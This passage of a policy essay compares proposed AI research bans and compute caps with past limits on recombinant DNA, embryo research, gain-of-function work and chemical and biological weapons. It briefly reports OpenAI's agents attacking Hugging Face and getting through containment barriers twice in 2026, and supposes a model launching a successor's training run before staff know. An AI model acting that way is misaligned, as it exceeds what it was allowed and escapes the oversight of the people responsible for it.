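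Suppose a laboratory tells a model to improve its successor. The model chooses a new training method, tests it on small networks and starts a larger run, and the staff read about it the next morning. The draft counts this as automated research. It probably wouldn't if a scientist had chosen the method and the model had only written the code. Section 14 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities that fit the description of an accelerant.

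Section 14 answers this objection well because it forbids an activity and covers no ideas. A mathematician could publish a new training algorithm without violating the section, and nobody would have to predict whether the algorithm would be important. Prosecutors could look for evidence of the forbidden activity in a laboratory's records, which would show who or what had chosen each experiment.

But the draft would catch some people by mistake. Engineers have long used software that tries many network designs and keeps the best. A doctoral student might use such a program to build a model that reads X-rays. The program would choose the design, train the model and test it, and the student would approve only the final result. The model would be narrow and no threat to anyone, yet section 6 refers to research on AI systems of every kind. The student could argue that the objective was a better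 X-ray reader rather than automated research. The prosecution could reply that the student had deliberately automated the research to build that reader. Companies that let software lay out the circuits of an AI chip would have a similar problem.

Section 22 offers individuals a defence, but they must prove that they did not intend to take part in the forbidden activity, that they couldn't reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The student knew what the program did, so the defence would probably fail.

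The definition is also easy to evade. A company could pay an employee to approve each stage of the research without understanding it. ControlAI anticipated this in section 5, on dangerous skills, which disregards human involvement that is only nominal, but section 6 has no such wording. A court might still refuse to count a meaningless approval, but in a criminal case it might give the defendant the benefit of the doubt.

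Section 14 also leaves it unclear whether a person commits the crime by working towards automated research or only by carrying it out. It forbids "activities falling within the description" of an accelerant, but an accelerant is an objective, not an activity. Section 18 refers to section 14(1), although section 14 has no subsections. Parliament could easily correct these errors.

A deeper limitation is that people can make progress without automating anything. If a human scientist discovered a method that made models far more capable, section 14 wouldn't apply. Other parts of the draft might apply if the scientist was trying to improve a dangerous skill or was reckless about whether the method would improve one.

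### The draft treaty's ban on research by its effects

Scher and colleagues want to close that gap with a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit both the computing power used for training and the research that makes training more efficient. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it.

The first reason is that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling steadily, by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today, the most that the treaty would allow, would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and the treaty wouldn't require approval for a run that small. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two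 years' progress. Finally, somebody might find an alternative to today's neural networks that needs far less computing power.

Article VIII of the treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs;
- methods for training models outside monitored facilities or for evading the limits on computing power;
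- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. An international office would sort restricted research into work that may continue under supervision and work that must stop. Countries would have to prevent people from doing the prohibited work, and could not fund, host, publish or even teach it.

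The first item on this list answers the objection less well than the British draft does, because it defines research by its effects. A scientist with a new training method often can't know whether it will save 5% of the computing power or 90% until someone has tried it. The office could answer questions in advance, but its officials would have no better way of knowing. Scher and colleagues partly recognise this problem, since they would require every country to have a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident.

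The proposed rules for medium-sized training runs would work better when officials don't know which ideas are dangerous, because officials would only have to list the methods they allow. Inspectors would check that these runs used only approved methods, for example from that list, and would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research. The drawback is that developers couldn't try anything new in those runs, including a method that made models safer, until officials had approved it. Smaller runs would need no approval, so developers could still use them to show that a new idea works.

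The treaty would also affect people who have no interest in superintelligence. A hospital team might find a way to train its X-ray model with a tenth of the usual computing power. If the method also worked for other networks, the team could lose its exemption. An engineer trying to reduce data centres' electricity use could fall under the ban on more efficient chips without training a model. A lecturer could break the rules by explaining a prohibited method to graduate students.

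Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be fairly broad within it. That seems optimistic for the chip industry. They estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, although the core technical staff are probably a small share.

### Three past discoveries

One way to test these approaches is to apply them to past discoveries that turned out to matter. Suppose that legislators had written four rules in the year before each discovery. The first bans a list of dangerous ideas, the second bans work aimed at human-level AI, and the third bans models with dangerous abilities such as hacking. The fourth uses the draft treaty's limits on computing power, requiring approval above 10^22 operations and imposing a ban above 10^24.

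| Discovery | List of ideas | Ban on the goal | Ban on dangerous abilities | Limit on operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 2017 | Probably missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Caught only if the list covered large language models | Probably caught, because of OpenAI's mission | Missed | Missed, but GPT-3 would have needed approval |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 2024 | Caught, along with much safety training | Probably caught, because of the developers' missions | Perhaps caught, after training | DeepSeek-R1 caught |

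Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They wanted to translate languages better and faster, and they trained their largest version for three and a half days on eight chips. A list of dangerous ideas from 2016 would more likely have included the methods behind AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. A ban on the goal of human-level AI wouldn't have applied to a translation program, and the program could do nothing dangerous. The training run used less than a hundredth of the computing power that would require approval under the treaty.

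Even the treaty's restriction on research would probably have missed the paper. The restriction covers dramatic savings in training general-purpose AI, whereas the Google team reported savings in translation, which is an application. The estimate of a 7.2-fold saving came seven years later. This is a problem for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives the 2017 paper as an example of why research must stop. A ban written in 2016 could have caught the paper only by covering almost all research on neural networks.

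The scaling-law papers contained no new algorithm. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error, L, falls smoothly as its developer uses more computing power, C, with the model's size and training data increased in step. The relation was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times as much computing power reduced the error by about 11%. A company could now estimate how much better a very large model would predict text before paying to train it. OpenAI had publicly committed itself to building human-level AI, so a ban on that goal would probably have covered the work. But a university group with no such mission could have made the same measurements on small models and published the same curve.

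A limit on computing power wouldn't have covered the measurements either, since none of the models was large enough. It would have covered GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later and which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. OpenAI would have needed approval for that run under the treaty's rules, so regulators would have had a chance to stop the first company that used the idea on a large scale, even though they had missed the idea itself.

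Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the method behind OpenAI's o1. A list of banned ideas written in 2023 could well have included it, because developers were already using reinforcement learning to improve chatbots. But they were using it partly to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a broad ban on reinforcement learning would have stopped safety work too. A ban on dangerous abilities might have covered the new models if evaluators had found that they were better at hacking, but by then the developer would have known that the method worked.

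The limit on computing power works best here. DeepSeek-R1, which used the same approach, took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total, according to Scher and colleagues. That is four times the treaty's maximum, but less than half the threshold in the American bill. Most of those operations went into the model DeepSeek started from, so once such a model is available, other developers can add the reasoning method with far less computing power.

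These cases seem to support Russell's doubts about banning ideas. They are less damaging to a ban on large training runs, which can stop the model that makes an idea dangerous without banning the idea itself. That advantage lasts only as long as dangerous models need large runs. The cases are also weak evidence of how much harm each rule would do, because all three discoveries succeeded. A list of banned ideas might have stopped hundreds of projects that would never have led anywhere.

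### American law on suppressing ideas

In the United States, a ban on ideas would also have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts might treat restrictions on AI. Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty, so their doubts about banning research are a concession from someone who wants to restrict it. On its page for the study, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute describes it as a starting point rather than the final word.

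Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, a government order that stops people from publishing something. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The case established that to get such an order, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people, and can't rely on an appeal to national security by itself.

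The government came closest to meeting that standard for a scientific idea in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979. The magazine The Progressive planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. A federal district court ordered the magazine not to publish the article. Then a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

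Both sides can cite this case. It shows that an American judge was willing to suppress an idea, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts, the Supreme Court never considered it, and the suppression failed within months. Mark and Scher add that the government had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, while nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI when they wrote in September 2025. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government more evidence to show a judge, but the attack did far less damage than a hydrogen bomb would. A paper on more efficient training would be several steps further from any disaster.

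Two encryption cases concerned whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the government treated such programs as munitions and required a licence. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that code could be speech. An appeals court also sided with him in 1999, but it distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The appeals court's ruling isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

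Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. Engineers write, read and discuss training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects them, especially in universities. It probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one and the weights instruct a machine rather than a person. Some still consider the question open, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026) re-examine it in *Securing the Weights*.

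If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model much more easily than it could stop a professor from publishing the method behind it. They think a licensing system could survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Secrecy rules for AI research would face the much stricter test from the Pentagon Papers case. Article VIII of the draft treaty, which bans publishing and teaching, would be especially vulnerable.

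One precedent for restricting teaching is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. In that 2010 case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred an American group from teaching conflict resolution to foreign organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the ruling would help the government defend limits on releasing dangerous models. It would help less with a ban on teaching, because lecturing students is much further from assisting a named terrorist group.

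In June 2026, before these questions were resolved, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The digital rights group EFF, which had helped bring the encryption cases, objected that code is still speech and that the government had not restricted comparable models. An essay for the Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic might be able to use an exemption in the export rules for software that is already widely available. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026), so the episode didn't produce a ruling on whether such an order violates the First Amendment. The controls also applied only to access to finished products and didn't forbid anyone to publish an idea.

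American law thus gives legislators another reason to regulate something other than ideas. Hardware is the safest choice, since the First Amendment doesn't cover it. A ban on carrying out automated AI research, like the one in the British draft, might also survive in court if it punished people for running the experiments but not for writing about them.

Rules on applications don't avoid the problem entirely. TechFreedom, a group that campaigns against much technology regulation, argues in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that bans on AI companions for children, or on expert advice from AI, restrict speech because of its content. Courts rarely uphold such restrictions. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* raises the same concern about restrictions on use. The argument is more convincing for a chatbot that gives legal advice than for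 a program that rejects job applicants, since an employer who discriminates can't usually escape the law by calling the rejection speech.

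## How earlier bans on research and weapons drew their lines

Governments and scientists have restricted dual-use work many times. Nuclear secrecy, as in the *Progressive* case, comes closest to a ban on ideas. Most other rules have applied to particular experiments, materials or uses, and some have lasted for decades. How well the restrictions worked has depended largely on how clearly they described the forbidden act, who decided doubtful cases, and what people could gain by breaking them.

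### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. They usually copied the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described them roughly as follows:

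- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that the strain didn't already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

They asked only that scientists think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile research.

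No law backed the request, and many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

The conference replaced the pause with graded rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. DNA from frogs or fish usually needed only the second level, while DNA from mammals needed the third because it might contain hidden viruses. A few experiments remained off limits,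 such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Berg and his co-organisers conceded that no classification could anticipate every situation, so they left each scientist to judge whether an experiment needed more protection than the rules suggested. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, based its own guidelines on this system in 1976 and relaxed them as time passed without the feared accidents. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards that would require less paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

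This precedent shows that scientists can identify dangerous experiments before anybody has been hurt, and that a pause can end in something more permissive than a ban. The 2023 open letter on AI asked for a pause of about the same length, but developers ignored it. Berg's committee included people who were doing the experiments, and they said exactly which ones to stop. They were also giving up very little money, because nobody had yet found a practical application for the technique.

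Two technical differences make Asilomar harder to copy for AI. A biologist's plan names the gene and the bacterium, so a colleague can usually tell which rule applies, but a developer's plan for a training run doesn't list the abilities the model will acquire. Biologists could also weaken the bacterium itself, whereas AI developers have no equally reliable way to make a capable model that can't operate outside the laboratory. They have to rely on external barriers, and OpenAI's agents got through such barriers twice in 2026.

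### Fourteen days, and the birth of edited children

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, thanking ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). One precedent he cited was the 1984 proposal by the philosopher Mary Warnock's committee to ban keeping human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. He repeated Baroness Harding's point that embryos could then survive there for only two days, so the committee had answered the moral question before the technology arrived. Researchers had in fact grown embryos for about five days by 1971, but the 14-day limit was still well beyond ordinary practice.

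In 1990, the British Parliament limited research on human embryos to the first 14 days of development. Researchers need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority and must stop earlier if the primitive streak appears. This is a faint line of cells that marks where the body will form, and after it appears the embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Development is gradual, so somebody could have defended day 12 or day 16, but with a fixed number, a researcher and an inspector will agree about whether an embryo has passed the limit.

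The limit has held well. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments. But once researchers could reach the limit, some wanted to extend it, and in 2024 the Authority itself recommended 28 days. Scientists have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which fall outside the limit because they aren't legally embryos. So even a rule with an exact number depends on a definition that new methods can get around.

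The 14-day rule was also easy to obey, because no laboratory stood to make a fortune by growing embryos for longer and no country feared that a rival would do so first. Warnock's example supports setting a limit early, while few people have a stake in crossing it. It is weak evidence of whether companies that have already spent billions of dollars on AI would respect one.

The rule on heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on to their own descendants, applies at a different point, when an edited embryo is placed in a womb. In 2016 the Authority allowed a London team to edit human embryos for research, but starting a pregnancy with one of them would have been a crime, even though the embryo and the editing method would have been the same.

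He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, took that step. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls in whom he had altered a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, and a third edited child was born the next year. Official Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but set no specific criminal penalty. A court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right.

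The rule didn't stop one determined scientist, and neither did his superiors. But scientists around the world condemned him, his government punished him, and nobody else announced such a birth in the next few years. Whether that record is good enough depends on how much harm a single violation can do. The experiment put three children at risk. If supporters of an AI ban are right that the first loss of control could be irreversible, a rule that deters all but one person would not be enough.

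### Defining dangerous research on viruses

American policy on gain-of-function research has had the most trouble with definitions. The term covers any research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of it is harmless. In the controversial work, scientists make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease to learn which natural mutations to watch for.

In early 2012 government advisers had to decide whether scientists should publish two papers on altering a deadly bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread between people. They first recommended removing some details, then voted to publish both papers in full, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). After that, the government focused on which experiments to fund.

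Two years later, federal laboratories had a run of accidents, including a possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The rule named three groups of viruses, but applying it still meant predicting what an experiment would produce. In a November FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that the pause exempted computer modelling but covered every influenza virus, including mild ones, and that the funding agency would decide unclear cases individually.

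NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists running them to assess their own work. Some of the projects that stopped turned out to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Undark that all his laboratory work on seasonal flu was put on hold even though he hadn't proposed to create a new virus. Officials expected to have a permanent policy within a year, but it took them three.

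From 2017 an anonymous committee reviewed risky proposals. In February 2022 one team applied for funding to study mutations that had already appeared in the virus that causes Covid-19, using a weakened version of the virus. In July 2024 the team learned that the committee had rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) in the New York Times, critics also complained that the system was largely secret and did not cover research without American government funding.

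A clearer policy was ready in May 2024. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). It never took effect. The day before it was due to start in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*), but they took more than 14 months.

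In the meantime NIH had to decide which existing projects were dangerous. Its infectious disease specialists listed those that might be, then removed the ones they judged harmless. NIH's leaders called that judgment inappropriate and ordered a pause on the full list, according to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. The same order covered more projects when administrators applied it than when scientists did, so who decides the doubtful cases can matter as much as the wording.

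*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research counts as dangerous if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or changing which species it can infect.

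The second condition has to exclude harmless research, because the list of outcomes is very broad. For example, vaccine makers often adapt flu viruses to grow well in hens' eggs, which arguably changes what the virus can infect, but no one expects a disaster from it. A single federal board is supposed to advise within 90 days on research that only might produce a dangerous result. Each year the board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work isn't covered.

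Officials describe this as a move from listing pathogens to assessing risk. A list of three viruses is easy to apply but leaves out every other virus. The new wording covers threats that nobody has made yet, such as mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. But it also leaves unclear how strict the policy will be. Lipsitch said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that the broadly defined categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks.

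This history is discouraging for anyone who hopes to define dangerous AI research in a single statute. After 12 years, even experts who want strict rules can't predict what the latest rules will cover. But AI evaluators can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network, while virologists have to infer from ferrets how a virus would spread among people, because testing this on people would be unthinkable.

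But enforcement would be harder for AI. The American government pays for much of the country's research on pathogens, so it can threaten to cut off a university's grants for up to five years. That threat would mean little to companies that raise their money from investors. The July policy doesn't yet cover privately funded biology either, although CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that officials will explore ways to control such research.

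### Forbidding a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, handles dual use differently. It treats all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as potential weapons unless somebody holds them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, or policing. The "types and quantities" must also be consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this purpose-based test the general purpose criterion.

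The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use large amounts of it to make plastics. A plastics factory may legally hold tonnes of it, but an army that loads it into shells is breaking the convention. Because the rule depends on purpose, the drafters didn't have to predict which chemicals people would discover later. The convention's lists of chemicals didn't include the nerve agent Novichok when Russian agents used it in Salisbury in 2018, but the attack was still illegal.

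The convention limits quantity as well as purpose for a short list of chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Governments must declare relevant factories, and international inspectors visit them. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the last of the declared stockpiles, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. But Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, including chlorine, which is too common to put on a restricted list.

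Lord Hunt also cited this convention in the Lords, as a treaty that has made the world safer. An AI law modelled on it would be quite different from the bills his allies support. It would allow the London firm to train a model to attack banks with their permission, because the firm's purpose is protective. ControlAI's draft excludes that kind of defence. Supporters of a ban could answer that superintelligence belongs on the short list with sarin. But sarin has hardly any peaceful uses, and people want superintelligence because they expect it to have many.

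The quantity test also works badly for software. Nobody needs 50 tonnes of a nerve agent for research, so an inspector who finds that much can infer a military purpose. But a single copy of a model's weights can serve a hospital or a criminal, and the file looks the same in both cases.

Some purposes are narrow enough for a much simpler rule. A 1995 protocol to the United Nations convention on inhumane weapons forbids armies to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and forbids governments to transfer them to anyone. It doesn't ban the lasers that surgeons, surveyors and gunners use. Blindness caused incidentally by a lawful laser, such as a rangefinder, isn't a violation, though armies must take precautions against it. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves the victim with vision worse than 20/200 on an eye test.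 Someone with 20/200 vision must be within 20 feet of an object to see it as well as a healthy eye does at 200.

A Chinese arms company was already offering a blinding laser for sale in 1995, but no army is known to have used one widely since. Governments gave up little by accepting the protocol on blinding lasers, because armies have many other ways to disable enemy soldiers. The protocol doesn't forbid developing or manufacturing the lasers. Its drafters could accept that gap because a blinding laser does no harm until somebody points it at a person.

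### Banning methods or banning uses

Each of these rules has a rough equivalent among the proposals for AI.

| Precedent | What the rule forbade | Closest rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Named experiments | A ban on letting AI run AI research |
| Embryo research | Continuing past a fixed point | A cap on training compute |
| Heritable gene editing | Starting a pregnancy | A ban on releasing a model that is legal to study |
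| Gain-of-function research | Public money for work with dangerous results | A capability-based rule |
| Chemical weapons | Holding chemicals for a hostile purpose | A ban on possessing a model in order to attack |
| Blinding lasers | Using or transferring one kind of weapon | A ban on a single application |

The 1974 pause is the best precedent for a ban on methods, but it covered only a few experiments for seven months, and most of the work then resumed under safeguards. With gain-of-function research, officials tried to make a similar ban permanent and general. None of these cases involved giving up a method as versatile as training neural networks. Even the embryo rules, which are among the strictest, prohibit only particular steps and leave the underlying techniques legal.

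The rules on chemical and laser weapons support banning particular uses of a technology instead of the technology itself. Both let a large and valuable industry continue, and the laser protocol does so with very little supervision. British ministers prefer this approach for AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering the Lords debate for the government, said that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

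Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who has worked on AI policy for years, had already objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. His objection is speculative for now, but weaker systems already raise part of the problem. A court can apply a rule about purpose only if there is a person whose purpose it can examine. Someone has to release phosgene for it to be used as a weapon, but no one at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A law modelled on the chemical convention would cover a criminal who used those agents as a weapon, but it might not cover a company that had only been careless. The bans on uses are therefore good precedents for dealing with misuse, but poor ones for dealing with accidents during development.

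### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Bill Joy took as his model in 2000, also defines what it bans by purpose. Countries may not develop or keep microbes or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Its wording is close to that of the later Chemical Weapons Convention, but it did not establish an inspection body.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and its military partners employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists used genetic engineering to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to what Berg's committee had asked biologists worldwide not to do. The National Library of Medicine's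 judgment that everyone observed the 1974 pause can therefore apply only to research that outsiders could see.

Other governments had reason to be suspicious. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty. Soviet scientists had often been told by their superiors that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they had no way to check.

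Lord Markham, a Conservative, made a similar argument in the Lords against a one-sided moratorium. North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and large facilities that other countries can observe, and he thinks superintelligence would be much easier to hide. Like Joy's warning about small groups, his argument applies better to copying a finished model than to training a new one.

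Biopreparat's disguise worked because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. A large data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter, but one used to train a forbidden model may look the same from the outside as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need some way to tell what the chips inside were doing.

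## Limits on computing power instead of ideas

Inspectors can count a data centre's chips even when they can't tell what the chips are doing, and many proposals for restricting AI rely on this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because the buildings that house them draw a lot of electricity. Governments can use export controls and licences to limit who gets advanced chips. Engineers can also measure computing power in operations, which gives lawmakers a number to use in legislation.

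Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and these factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and the machines that print the circuits. A regulator could therefore record most new chips before anyone installed them. Chips already sold are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

Campaigners have wanted a worldwide limit on computing power for some time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one in a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues later drafted a much more detailed treaty. One precedent they cite for a numerical limit is a 1974 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

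### From parameters to operations

Developers can estimate the training compute of a typical language model before they start, using a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the network multiplies and adds about once per parameter to make its prediction, which accounts for two of the six operations. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, needs

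6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The table compares this run with the main thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | The example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10^22 | The developer needs approval | Above |
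| Draft treaty, ban | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model | Above, so forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes a "systemic risk" and adds duties | Below |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10^25 | Work stops during the pause | Below |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer has reporting duties | Below |

So a model that would trigger none of the extra duties in the EU or California uses more than six times as much computing power as the treaty would allow. The gap is this wide because the European and Californian thresholds were meant to pick out the largest models, while Scher and colleagues chose a level below the one at which they expect models to be dangerous.

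### The draft treaty's ceilings and chip register

A company that wants to train a new model after the treaty takes effect first estimates the total number of operations. It can't lower the total by switching to less precise arithmetic, because the treaty's figure is the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

If the total is below 10^22, the company can start without telling anyone. If it is between 10^22 and 10^24, the company's government must first report the run to the treaty's technical body, with the training code, the data and the estimate. Both American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities look worrying. Above 10^24 the run is illegal, although the body may grant exemptions for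 work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so governments could not take them back, but they could stop people from making large improvements to them.

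The ceilings depend on a second set of rules about chips, which measure computing power in H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups, move them if necessary and submit a register of each one's location, chip types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require approval and 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

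The two sets of rules complement each other. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need about two years to reach 10^24, so a small company with an undeclared cluster could hardly break the ban quickly or by accident.

But a government that hid a larger cluster could break the limit quickly. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. For anything smaller, inspectors would rely on the country's own police, sales records and interviews with technicians. On the treaty's assumptions, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so a dishonest government could do a forbidden training run in a data centre a tenth the size of those that foreign agencies could probably find.

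### Customer records and a building ban

ControlAI's draft bill for Britain also regulates computing power but sets no ceiling on it. Section 4 defines computing power as the capacity of hardware designed or set up mainly to speed up AI work, and requires the Secretary of State (in British law, any of several senior ministers) to list it as a "precursor resource". Under section 12, the Secretary of State would designate important suppliers, starting with those that provide a large share of the national total. Each designated supplier would have to record its customers, how much computing power they get and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. It would also regularly report its total capacity and largest customers to the government. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that somebody was using its chips to commit an offence under the bill.

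These records would show the government who could train a very large model, but training one would not break section 12. The records would work better for rented chips than for chips a company owns. The definition of a supplier includes anyone who "controls" computing power, so the Secretary of State could designate a laboratory with its own data centre. The laboratory would have to report its capacity, but its list of customers would reveal little if it was its own main customer.

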